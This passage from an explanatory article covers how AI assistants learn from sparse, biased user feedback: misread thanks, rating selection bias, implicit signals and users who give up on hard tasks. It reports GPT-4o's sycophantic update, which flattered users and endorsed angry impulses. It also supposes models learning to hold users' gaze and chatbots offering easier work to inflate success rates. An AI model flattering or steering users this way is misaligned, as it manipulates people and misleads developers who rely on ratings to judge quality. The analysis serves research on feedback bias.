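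Three of the runs ended with scores of 54 to 61 out of 100, close to the 63 of a version that was always given the true outcome. The other two ended at 14 to 19, about what an untrained assistant would score. Silence explains little of the shortage of praise, since the customers were silent only 20% of the time. They called a purchase perfect only if it matched every detail of the request, which an assistant seldom managed early in training. An assistant that rarely succeeds gets little praise to learn from, so it may keep failing.

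Kongsilp then made the customers more realistic, and some of them thanked the assistant warmly for trying before leaving empty-handed. A separate model that interpreted their reactions misclassified these thanks as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from between one and three such failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether a reaction was a judgment of the result, and four of its five runs did well for two weeks. But the lessons, though correct, were too few to keep the assistant at that level, and by day 60 it did no better than one that judged its own work.

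In a customer-service task, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. A model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for. People can only react to what they know, so getting more of them to respond wouldn't have helped.

Feedback that is missing by chance does less damage. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) simulated users who gave no feedback on a random half of the tasks. For those tasks, the agent used criteria drawn from the task instead of assuming that the user was dissatisfied, and it still improved substantially. This is easier than learning from real users, who don't choose at random when to respond.

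### Who rates a chatbot?

When a model learns only from users' responses, only the users who respond influence it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Small tests with users had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

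OpenAI doesn't describe how training treated answers that nobody rated, so the episode isn't clear evidence about silence. It does show that ratings aren't a safe measure of quality, even when users can give both positive and negative ones.

Two buttons don't reveal how many people are satisfied, either. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and gets 20 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. All of these explanations fit:

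| People who are satisfied | Satisfied people who press thumbs up | Dissatisfied people who press thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 20% |

If the company ignores the 940 silent conversations, it will conclude that 33% of people are satisfied. Counting them as "no" gives 2%, and counting them as "yes" gives 96%.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe this as a problem with two equations and three unknowns, so they add outside knowledge of how people use the buttons. Their method groups conversations by topic and assumes that about 7% of satisfied people respond and that dissatisfied people are typically about 2.5 times as likely to respond, though both figures can vary between topics. In the example, a ratio of 2.5 would imply that 56% of people are satisfied. The method treats ratios from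 about 1.4 to 4.6 as quite plausible, which would put satisfaction between 41% and 70%.

They tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. They counted high-scoring answers as satisfactory, then simulated users who rated some answers and ignored the rest. The simulated users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. These are the estimates from one simulation:

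| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share | 62% |
| Average of the ratings | 26% |
| Weight topics by how often people rate them | 38% |
| Assume the same response rates for every topic | 85% |
| Use outside knowledge of response rates | 55% (range 38% to 72%) |

Giving more weight to topics with few ratings fails to correct the bias because topic isn't its main cause. Within each topic, dissatisfied people are still more likely to respond.

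The test favours the successful method. The simulated response rate for good answers ranged from 2% to 12%, averaging the 7% that the method assumed, and the typical ratio was also close to its assumption. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the simple average was off by 2.5 percentage points and the corrected estimate by 12.5. The simulated users also rated about 17% of answers, while Morandi and Viswanathan put the usual rate for real users at 0.5% to 5%. They call cold start a "hard wall" because the method can't work without some initial feedback.

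Even with a correct overall estimate, a developer wouldn't know which individual answers to reward. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats an unlabelled answer as one the user may have liked, and estimates how likely people are to respond to each answer. On one public dataset, the reward model's R² (a measure of how closely its predictions match the real scores, where 1 is perfect) was 0.79. Assuming that no unlabelled answer was good lowered this to 0.68. Ignoring differences in response rates lowered R² by 13% on that dataset and by 30% on another.

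Developers can also look for reactions that people give without pressing anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 people as they read chatbot answers and used webcams to track their gaze. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 55% to 64%. The signals could make some silences informative, but only for people who agree to webcam eye tracking. A model trained on the signals might also learn to write answers that hold people's gaze.

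### People who stop asking

Users can also stop supplying the data a model learns from. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that someone who finds a chatbot bad at difficult writing tasks may stop giving it any, so the company gets no ratings on those tasks. If the company then releases a model that does them well, a short test may find little improvement, because people who have given up on those tasks need time to discover that the new model can do them.

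The remaining ratings can look better too. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If people send equal numbers of each, its success rate is 65%. If they give up on most of the hard tasks and easy ones become 80% of what they send, the rate rises to 80% although the chatbot hasn't changed. A chatbot can cause this shift by ending its answers with offers of easier work. The paper recommends measuring performance separately for different kinds of task, which would keep the easy tasks from hiding failures on the hard ones. The company would still have to find out what people no longer ask for.
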